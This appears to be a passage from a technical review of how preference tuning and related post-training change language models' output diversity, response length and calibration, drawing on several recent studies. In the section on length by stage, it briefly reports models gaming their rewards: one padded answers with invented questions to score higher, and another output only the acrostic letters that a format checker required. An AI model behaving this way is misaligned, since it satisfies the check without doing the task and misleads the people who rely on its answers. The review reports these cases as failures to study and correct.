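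Average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses out of 16 to about 1.8. The low sampling temperature reduced the base model's diversity by about 11% compared with the recommended temperature of 1.0. This made the gap between the base and final models look slightly smaller, so the temperature doesn't explain the loss.

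The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, a single DPO run on one set of preference pairs removed 63% of the base model's diversity on CRUXEval, which includes predicting the output of short programs, and 53% on CNN/DailyMail news summaries. It removed only 2% on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and increased diversity by 21% on GSM8K, the school-level word problems.

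Lexical and semantic diversity often changed in opposite directions. On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repetition within individual stories, which lowers EAD, the lexical measure, may have contributed to the base model's low score. From EAD alone, a researcher would have concluded that post-training had made the stories far more varied.

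Most of the RL-Zero models had learned little, which makes RL-Zero's 93% less impressive. The four standard models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An exception was a version that trained on code for longer. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its overall semantic diversity on that task was slightly higher than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a large gain in skill without reducing overall semantic diversity. But RL-Zero skips both SFT and DPO, so it can't show which of them reduced diversity in the other lines.

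### How far the training data explains the differences

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data's composition determines where in training diversity collapses. They argue that SFT on text from only two teachers narrowed the Think line's outputs immediately, while the Instruct line's broader data delayed the largest part of the loss until DPO. Olmo 3's design makes this conclusion difficult to establish.

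Because the Instruct line's SFT began from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, the actual sequence of training was as follows.

| Checkpoint | Share of the base model's diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 100% |
| After SFT on the Think data | 38% |
| After further SFT on the Instruct data | 62% |
| After DPO on the Instruct pairs | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 34% |

SFT on the Instruct data restored 24 percentage points of diversity to a model that had already collapsed, rather than removing 38% of it. This is good evidence that SFT can increase the diversity of a model's answers as well as reduce it, but it doesn't show what the same data would have done to the base model.

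DPO brought the Instruct model's diversity back close to its level before the second round of SFT. On CNN/DailyMail, semantic diversity was 0.083 after the Think SFT, 0.223 after the Instruct SFT and 0.075 after DPO. DPO may have undone a recent and fragile change, or it may have narrowed the model regardless of its earlier training. Training an Instruct model directly from the base model would help distinguish these explanations.

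The preference pairs differed too. Both lines drew on the same pool of prompts, but the Instruct pairs had the thinking mode switched off. They also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. These differences could explain why DPO removed more diversity from the Instruct line.

Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the contrast mainly to the state of each model before DPO. They argue that in a collapsed model the preferred and rejected responses are both close to the model's usual answer, which makes the updates small. This explanation doesn't fit the DPO loss very well, because every pair starts with the same weight whatever the model's diversity. The pairs are also stored text, so they don't become more alike when the model's own answers do. A simpler possibility is that the Think model already had little diversity before DPO, so it couldn't lose much more.

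The SFT datasets differ in several ways besides the number of teachers. The Instruct data includes examples of calling external functions and leaves out reasoning traces. The study's advice against distilling from only one or two teachers is plausible, but no experiment varied only the number of teachers. All the evidence comes from one model family at one size. The study calls for direct tests of data composition, and it describes the data as affecting when and how sharply diversity falls, but not the level it finally reaches. The similar final levels are weak evidence of a general floor, because one line descends from the other.

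The researchers also tested whether writing out reasoning causes the loss of diversity. They made the Think models answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning section, and report that this recovered no diversity. That is broadly true for mathematics and programming, but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail.

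Quality fell at the same time. A judge model had preferred the Think model's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time, and this rate fell to 50%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore have been poor summaries. The result still means that the way a model produces its answer can affect its measured diversity, at least on some tasks.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

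A model's responses become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity across all 16 responses and again across only the correct ones, using tasks where a program can check the answer.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in diversity among correct responses by the drop among all responses, so a high figure means most of the loss remains when only correct responses are counted.

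| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

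Karouzos and colleagues report shares of 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. These differ most from the table on MBPP. Another of their measures, which compares the structure of correct programs, suggests that the narrowing on MBPP was substantial. The measure fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 in Think.

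The HumanEval figures should be read with some caution because the base model solved so few of the problems. The calculation includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's score probably comes from the easier problems, which may allow less variety. A real loss of diversity on the harder problems would not appear in the figures.

This split resolves part of a dispute. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Lake, Choi and Durrett argued that the apparent loss of diversity is quality control. That seems largely right on HumanEval, but on IFEval most of the loss remains among responses that follow the instructions.

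Diversity among correct answers helps when a user samples many responses and takes the most common answer, a method called voting. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model had about twice as much diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had far less room to improve regardless of its diversity.

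Answers cannot be filtered for correctness when a question has no correct answer, and some of the largest losses occurred on such questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Its logical score stayed slightly above 1, so its answers still contradicted one another about as often as they agreed. The model may have continued to express different positions, or it may merely have been inconsistent. The measures count differences between answers but do not identify which viewpoints have disappeared.

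### Five algorithms on one summarisation task

The same group had published a more controlled comparison of algorithms in January 2026. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Karouzos and colleagues trained models with PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO needs no reference model and combines SFT on the preferred response with a penalty on the rejected one.

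The source domain was Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries, and the target domain was CNN/DailyMail news articles. The researchers measured diversity on the news articles, with 16 summaries per article at a temperature of 1.0. The table shows semantic diversity after SFT and after each preference algorithm. Only the SFT data differs between the first three rows, which all use the Reddit preferences. For the last row, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the SFT examples and the preferred responses for the news articles.

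| SFT data | SFT only | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Teacher-written news summaries | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

All five algorithms in the first row reduce diversity, so the loss looks like an effect of the preference-tuning stage. PPO and DPO lose about half and KTO very little, but KTO may have preserved diversity by changing the model less. DPO's learning rate was 12.5 times KTO's and ten times that of PPO and GRPO. All four used a nominal KL penalty strength of 0.1, but they could still have drifted from the original model by different amounts, and the study does not report the realised KL.

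PPO and GRPO had the same learning rate and nominal penalty, so the gap between them is more informative. Their summaries of the news articles beat the reference summaries at almost the same rate, 59.7% for PPO and 58.8% for GRPO, yet GRPO kept much more diversity. The choice of algorithm could plausibly explain this difference, although each was run only once and they could still have drifted by different amounts.

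Some of the diversity lost in the first row may also have come from errors that DPO removed. The SFT model had learned to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries of news articles beat the reference only 36% of the time. DPO raised this to 58%. Poor summaries can differ from each other because they contain different errors, and the study did not separately measure diversity among good summaries.

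After SFT on news, the algorithms no longer differ in diversity. The results for DPO, KTO and ORPO prove little, because their win rates on both domains were within about two points of the SFT model's, so they may hardly have changed it. PPO raised the win rate from 55% to 60% on news and lowered it from 66% to 45% on Reddit, and GRPO raised it to 63% on news, but diversity on the news articles stayed at 0.31. Preference tuning can evidently change a model's performance without reducing its diversity on this measure.

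In the last row, SFT on the teacher's text had already reduced diversity to 0.07 before any preference tuning. Someone comparing the finished DPO model with one trained on Reddit data could easily attribute the collapse to DPO, which didn't cause it. PPO and GRPO roughly tripled the collapsed model's diversity. GRPO's summaries still beat the reference 80% of the time, three percentage points less than after SFT alone, so most of the added variety probably didn't come from poor summaries.

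Karouzos and colleagues attribute the resilience of PPO and GRPO to exploration (sampling new responses during training) and to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is an unlikely explanation because the reference model was presumably the collapsed SFT checkpoint. Exploration is more plausible, but the study doesn't test it separately.

The student also used the teacher's style across different prompts. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began with "The article discusses" and continued with a similar series of phrases. Exact matching found this pattern in about 10% of the student's summaries, almost the same as the teacher's 10.5%. The rate was 0.2% in human summaries and in those of models trained on Reddit. The diversity scores in the table compare summaries of the same article, so they can't measure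 similarity across articles.

### Using DPO to restore diversity

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) directly tests whether DPO always reduces a model's diversity, whatever the preferences reward. It uses ordinary DPO training with ReDiPO, a way of building preference pairs that reward unusual answers.

They started from released chat models, called instruct models, and 5,535 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the instruct model and 16 from its base model. The instruct model rewrote the base model's responses in its own style while keeping their content. An automated judge then removed unsafe responses, and a reward model removed those that followed the instructions poorly.

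The researchers gave each remaining response a diversity score of 1 minus its similarity to the closest other response. They then paired responses with similar rewards, labelled the one with the higher diversity score as preferred, and kept the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in diversity. The preference labels therefore mostly reflected how unusual a response was, not how good it was.

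Under the shared objective, such preferences can increase variety. Suppose a model asked to name a combat sport says boxing 80% of the time, and judo and karate 10% each. If the pairs favour each rare answer over boxing by odds of 4 to 1, the optimum at β = 1 is 50% boxing and 25% for each of the others. Entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.04 nats. At β = 0.1, however, the preference is applied so strongly that boxing, a valid answer, almost vanishes. The model then splits its answers between judo and karate, with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

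Samuel and colleagues measured the result on NoveltyBench, a test that takes ten responses to the same prompt and groups those that are functionally equivalent. The figures below are the average number of distinct groups. For the ordinary DPO runs, the researchers chose pairs by instruction-following reward alone and trained for the same number of steps. DivPO is an earlier method that tries to select pairs for both quality and diversity.

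| Model | Base | Instruct | Ordinary DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the diversity gap between the instruct and base models. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO gave 3.67 distinct answers with one choice of preference pairs and 7.42 with the other. Both runs used the same loss function and starting model, so this large difference comes from the training setup. When asked to name a combat sport, the instruct and ordinary DPO versions of Llama almost always chose boxing, while the ReDiPO version also offered wrestling, judo and karate.

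Removing parts of the procedure on OLMo-3-7B shows that the preference for unusual answers produced most of the gain in diversity. When the pairs were chosen at random instead, the diversity score was 5.76, close to the instruct model's 5.57, so DPO on these responses had little effect on diversity by itself. The score was 6.64 without the rewriting step and 7.21 without the quality filter.

The added variety came with lower scores on some other measures. Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74% to 68%, although ordinary DPO reduced it further, to 65%. Qwen's score for conversational quality fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. Another method, DDPO, gives more weight to pairs with a diverse preferred response. In a separate test on Qwen, it produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO, but the model followed instructions much less reliably.

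All these results come from single runs on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the training adjusted only small sets of added parameters. The developers of the instruct models had also already post-trained them. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can restore lost variety, but it doesn't establish that a model trained this way from its SFT checkpoint would keep its variety throughout.

### Stories with different details and the same structure

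Training that increases the number of distinct answers can still leave stories similar in structure. In one NoveltyBench prompt, the user asks for a monster and its backstory for a game about a child lost underground. The original Qwen3-4B instruct model repeatedly invented translucent child-spirits with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. After ReDiPO, its ten responses included a glass watcher, a stone spider and an obsidian sentinel. Samuel and colleagues describe the ten responses as ten distinct types.

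The excerpts still have much in common. Of the three that Samuel and colleagues quote in their main comparison, two have names beginning with "Gloom", one describes fading memories, and one traces the monster to the silence of a lost child. The instruct model already favoured these themes. A few examples can't measure how common this is, but they illustrate how a test can count two stories as different because their monsters differ, even though both rest on the same idea. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover variation in style or in long creative writing.

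Semantic scores can also miss repeated plots, because an embedding summarises a whole story. Two stories about different subjects can have embeddings that are far apart even if their plots develop in the same order. Detecting the repetition would require comparing the sequence of events, both among stories for one prompt and across prompts.

### What survives as a stage effect

Preference tuning does not always reduce diversity, so the loss is not an effect of the stage itself. PPO and GRPO made the outputs of a collapsed summarisation model more varied, and DPO did the same for three chat models when the preference pairs favoured unusual answers. In the matched study, SFT on a teacher's text reduced diversity more than any preference algorithm did.

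The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that preference tuning usually makes the answers to a prompt more alike in meaning when the preferences reward quality and the starting model's answers are still varied. DPO reduced semantic diversity in 26 of the 30 combinations of task and training line in Olmo 3, and all five algorithms reduced it in the Llama model that had learned only from Reddit. Kirk's group had found the same with PPO. These results fit the shared objective, in which a weak penalty lets the model concentrate on the responses with the highest reward.

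The size of this tendency is uncertain. Some of the lost diversity consists of errors, whose removal is an improvement, and only the April 2026 study separates these from the rest of the loss. None of the three recent studies compares algorithms at equal realised KL, so a method that appears to protect diversity may only have changed the model less.

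## Longer and shorter responses

Preference tuning can also change how much a model writes. When DPO or PPO makes a model wordier, the extra length must come from something other than the KL-penalised objective, which favours neither long nor short text. Raters may prefer long answers, or reward models may score them higher. The preferred responses in the training pairs may be longer for some other reason, such as a wordier writer. The loss may also treat long and short responses differently because it sums terms over tokens.

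### Raters, reward models and pairs

Human raters tend to choose longer answers. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) studied MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of responses. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. We can't determine from these votes whether the annotators were biased or the longer answers were better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every annotator's bias toward length goes up and the true value of length goes down by the same amount, the probability of every vote stays the same.

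*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the judge by comparing two ways of labelling the same responses. One took the larger model's response as the preferred one, and the other asked GPT-4o to choose. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per response.

Reward models can learn the same preference. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Singhal and colleagues that linked the wordiness of RLHF models to a bias toward longer responses in the preference data. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), from the company T-Tech, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by GRPO with two different reward models. Responses to the company's own test prompts averaged 286 tokens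 with a general reward model and 362 with one trained partly on the company's preference data. On a public test the two averages were identical, so the effect of a reward model on length can depend on the prompts.

Preference pairs can favour longer responses even when nobody has judged which response is better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a preference mix for OLMo 2, it was longer in only 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. A model trained on the Qwen pairs could learn to write longer responses just because the larger model does.

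### The sum over tokens in the DPO loss

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, therefore write DPO's margin as

m = β × Σ_{t=1..T_w} log [π(y_w,t) / π_ref(y_w,t)] − β × Σ_{t=1..T_l} log [π(y_l,t) / π_ref(y_l,t)]

where y_w,t and y_l,t are the tokens at position t, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it, and T_w and T_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

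Suppose one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The model has not learned to favour either response's words over the other's.

| | Preferred response has 300 tokens | Preferred response has 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of preferred response | 15 | 5 |
| Log-ratio of rejected response | 5 | 15 |
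| DPO margin | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Loss with log-ratios averaged over tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The DPO loss was 0.69 before training, so a uniform change lowered it in one case and raised it in the other. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred responses, so pairs with these responses contribute more to the updates and the model becomes wordy.

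The middle step of this argument is doubtful. DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.27 when the preferred response is longer and 0.73 when it is shorter, so a large margin m reduces a pair's influence. But a long preferred response adds 300 token gradients to the update, while a short one adds 100. We can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger. Summing over tokens is not a mistake, because the optimum that DPO shares with PPO depends on the probability of the whole response.

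Length-normalised losses, such as LN-DPO and SimPO, divide by the number of tokens. Lu and colleagues propose SamPO, which randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. The ordinary DPO formula does not divide by length, although *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as already length-normalised. That study used an explicitly normalised loss for six open models.

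Length normalisation doesn't remove a preference for length in the preference pairs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of ending its response at each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average to 200. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, this change alone raises the DPO margin by 0.10 at β = 0.1. The margin rises by 0.09 if the log-ratios are averaged over tokens and then multiplied by the pair's average length to keep the same scale. It rises by about 0.05 under SamPO, so all three losses reward the model for stopping later.

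### Lower β and a penalty on length

Park and colleagues measured how much DPO exaggerates a small difference in length in the data. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Preferred responses were only 5% to 8% longer, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

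Answers became longer as β fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.05. The shared objective predicts this if reward rises even slightly with length.

To counter the effect, Park and colleagues subtract α from the reward for each token in a response. This adds α × (T_w − T_l) to the margin in the DPO loss. With α at 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

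The penalty made answers much shorter with little loss of quality. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH-RLHF and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Low-β models with the penalty produced answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β at 0.5. Their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR.

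These low-β models also had a higher realised KL than the models whose length they matched. Across all the runs, length and KL were only weakly correlated. A model can therefore drift a long way without becoming wordy, so response length is a poor measure of drift.

### Separating the pairs by length

Lu and colleagues varied both the preference data and the loss. They selected 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the preferred response was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, then trained the Tülu 2 13B SFT model on each set with DPO and with SamPO. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. The SFT model scored 49.7 before this training.

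| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

With DPO, training on the pairs with shorter preferred responses lowered the score by 10.4 points compared with the other set. With SamPO, the difference was only 1.0 point. The largest drop was on IFEval, the instruction-following test, where the score fell from 37% to 6% after DPO on these pairs, but only to 34% after SamPO. So the large drops required both the shorter preferred responses and the ordinary DPO loss.

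This result is evidence that DPO can fail on pairs with short preferred responses. It is weaker evidence that DPO's loss makes models verbose, because Lu and colleagues did not report response lengths for the split. Choosing pairs by length may also have changed the kinds of prompts in each set.

### How well the corrections work

The table gives response lengths, in tokens, from other experiments with the same losses. The first two rows come from Lu and colleagues and the last two from Ferrara and colleagues, who averaged their DPO results over three random seeds. "Length penalty" is the method of Park and colleagues.

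| Starting model and preference data | Before | DPO | Length penalty | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B SFT, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B after SFT, MultiPref | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, MultiPref | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 |

How much DPO lengthens responses depends on the starting model. DPO on UltraFeedback made Tülu 2's responses 42% longer but didn't change the length of Llama 3's. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's response length stayed the same because Meta had already trained the model with SFT, RLHF and DPO.

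The length penalty shortened responses in all four cases. SamPO shortened them on UltraFeedback, but on MultiPref it made the smaller model wordier than DPO did and had no clear effect on the larger one. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were also longer than DPO's (70 tokens compared with 54). If the sum over tokens were the main cause of verbosity, SamPO should have helped more consistently.

Another result from MultiPref suggests that DPO amplifies length more than other features. The annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length. DPO made the smaller model's responses 33% longer but raised its use of Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. This comparison is rough because a response either contains Markdown or doesn't, while its length has no fixed upper limit.

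Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, adds a learned bias term to the margin whenever one response is much longer than the other. The term can account for part of the annotators' choice that the model would otherwise have to fit. On the smaller model, responses were 341 tokens long with BA-DPO and 385 with DPO. Both methods gave the same KL per token from the SFT model, so drift can't explain the difference in length.

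BA-DPO removed about half of the added length, while the length penalty removed 77% to 89%. But the penalty may have overcorrected, because the penalised models predicted the annotators' choices less well on new pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as a reversed bias.

Other changes to the loss shorten responses, though less predictably. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports responses 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than those after DPO. *AdaDPO* (2026), which balances the gradients from the preferred and rejected responses, gave shorter responses than DPO in 12 of 16 combinations of learning rate and β, so a comparison at only one setting could have given the opposite answer.

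### When preference tuning shortens responses

Preference tuning doesn't always make a model wordier. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia models on HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets on which Park and colleagues had found that DPO led to very verbose responses. The paper compared PPO, DPO and its own method, P3O, which updates the model using the difference in reward between two new responses.

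| | SFT | PPO | DPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 112.7 | 109.0 | 88.8 | 80.5 |
| KL from SFT model, per response | 0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 9.8 |

All three methods shortened the responses. One likely reason this differs from Park and colleagues' result is that the DPO here was online, with labels from a reward model, while they trained on stored pairs. Another may be the length of the SFT model's responses, which already averaged 113 tokens, well above the 80 that Park and colleagues measured for preferred responses in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on these preferences may therefore have given higher scores to answers shorter than the SFT model's.

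The 20-token gap between PPO and DPO can't be attributed to the algorithms alone. DPO had drifted further from the SFT model, and Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO, reused it for the other methods, and chose the highest-reward checkpoint from each run. P3O's responses were shorter than DPO's even though its KL was lower, which again shows that drift and length needn't go together.

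Offline training can shorten responses too. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) started from an SFT model that averaged 1,254 tokens on ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests. The average fell to 921 after DPO, 796 after SimPO and 516 after KTO, but rose to 1,588 after CPO, which, like SimPO, has no reference model. Starting from an instruct model that averaged 580 tokens, the same four methods produced averages between 505 and 631. The choice of loss affected length much more for the SFT model than for the instruct model.

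When the preferred responses are very short, a model can learn to output almost nothing. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used multiple-choice questions whose preferred responses followed a brief template. DPO reduced the model's output to about 15 words, while IPO, KTO and SamPO reduced it to two words, just the answer. SamPO was meant to correct a bias toward long responses, but on these data it moved the model further toward the short preferred responses.

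Preference tuning can thus make the same kind of model wordier or terser. The direction depends on the preference pairs or reward model, the responses the model already gives and the loss, not on the tuning stage itself.

### Length by stage in recent recipes

Tsymboi and colleagues measured response length while developing their training recipe on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average number of tokens per response on a Russian version of ArenaHard and on the company's own test.

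| Training | ArenaHard, Russian | Company's test |
|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-8B | 1,116 | 221 |
| SFT | 1,388 | 308 |
| DPO | 2,064 | 384 |
| DPO with more short preferred responses | 2,010 | 375 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 1,274 | 362 |
| GRPO with a length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 1,220 | 320 |

On ArenaHard, the DPO model's responses were 85% longer than the released model's. Part of that increase came from SFT on a larger model's responses, which had already added 272 tokens, so comparing only these two models overstates the effect of preference tuning. DPO then lengthened responses by 49% over the SFT model, and changing the balance of the preference pairs barely reduced that rise.

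Replacing DPO with GRPO did not solve the problem by itself. When the reward came only from a reward model, the model learned to lengthen its responses by inventing extra questions and answering them, which earned more reward. Tsymboi and colleagues stopped this by reducing the reward for responses much longer than a larger Qwen model's responses to the same prompts. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 shortened responses a little more. This change also raised the ArenaHard score from 82.7 to 86.0 but lowered the score on the company's test from 59.1 to 58.3. The final GRPO model scored slightly higher than the DPO model on ArenaHard and used 41% fewer tokens.

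GRPO made responses too short in separate runs, where the reward came from a program that checked whether each response obeyed instructions about its form. One prompt asked how many people in a sample would have allergies and required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only those seven letters, which passed the check without answering the question. DPO on the same instruction-following data had made responses about 1.5 times as long.

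*Olmo 3* also reports a length bias in its unfiltered preference pairs. Controlling length during DPO substantially shortened the model's responses. Doing so lowered some benchmark scores at first, but produced a better model after the reinforcement learning that followed. Comparing scores immediately after DPO would therefore have favoured the wordier model, which was the worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

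Stages without preference judgments can change length too. In *DeReason* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shortened high-scoring responses from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000, because the SFT model's responses were very long to begin with. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of models from Mistral, describes a change in the opposite direction. Adding long reasoning examples to the SFT data improved scores in science and mathematics but also made the chat model reflect and backtrack excessively.

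### Judges that favour length

If a judge prefers long answers, a model can win more comparisons just by writing more. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with text-davinci-003. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. Better models might also write more, so the correlation doesn't measure the bias directly.

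For the released Tülu 2 13B models, a statistical correction for response length reduced the measured gain from DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Lu and colleagues report that DPO raised the average response from 262 to 382 tokens and the uncorrected win rate from 5.1% to 11.5%. With the correction, the win rate rose from 10.0% to 13.7%.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) used another correction, AdapAlpaca, which compares each response with a reference answer of similar length. The table gives the increase in win rate from DPO for three sizes of Tülu 2.

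| Model size | AlpacaEval | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Matching the lengths removed between 16% and 32% of the apparent gain, so length explains only part of DPO's improvement as measured by the judge. For the 13B model, one of the two corrections removes about a fifth of the gain and the other about two-fifths, so the exact size of the inflation is uncertain.

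Reward models used as judges have the same problem. In the MultiPref experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's scores rose almost consistently with response length, from 4.9 for the SFT model to 6.7 for SamPO. DPO scored 6.5 and BA-DPO 6.1, but Ferrara and colleagues could not tell whether BA-DPO scored lower because its answers were worse or only because they were shorter.

But judges don't always favour longer responses. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with SimPO, its responses averaged 15 tokens, and some consisted only of "Sure!". GPT-4 preferred them to the SFT model's responses 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's responses of 250 tokens.

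## Calibration and overconfidence

Researchers often describe preference-tuned models as overconfident, meaning their confidence exceeds their accuracy. Studies measure three kinds of confidence, and a model can be well calibrated on one but badly calibrated on another.

### Three kinds of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each answer option a probability. Some probability also goes to tokens that are not options, so researchers usually divide by the total for the options:

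confidence in option j = π(j|x) / Σ π(k|x)

where the sum runs over all the options. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, "B" 0.05 and the rest to words such as "The", its raw confidence in A is 0.45 and its normalised confidence is 0.90. The choice between them can change the result. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested Gemma-3-4B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its normalised confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while its raw confidence did slightly worse than chance.

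For open-ended questions, which have no list of options to compare, researchers can use a self-check. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and calculate P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) from the next-token probabilities.

The model can also state its confidence as a number, such as 8 out of 10. It writes this number as text, so the number need not match the probabilities the model assigned to the answer. A model could write "9 out of 10" after nearly every answer because it was trained on examples with that pattern.

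Findings on one kind of confidence don't carry over to another because training can change each separately. A reward for choosing the right option acts on answer probabilities but may never involve a self-check or a stated number. Xie and colleagues report that GLM-4-9B had an average ECE of 0.04 on four classification tasks, measured with answer probabilities, and 0.21 on three other tasks, measured with self-checks. The tasks differed too, so the gap doesn't come only from the kind of confidence, but the first result would have predicted the second poorly.

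### What ECE measures and misses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. On the 50 hard questions, it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.60 and is right 30 times. On the 50 easy ones, it gives 0.90 and is right 45 times. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

Training then raises these probabilities to 0.92 and 1.00 without changing any of the chosen answers. The ECE becomes

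0.5 × |0.60 − 0.92| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 1.00| = 0.21

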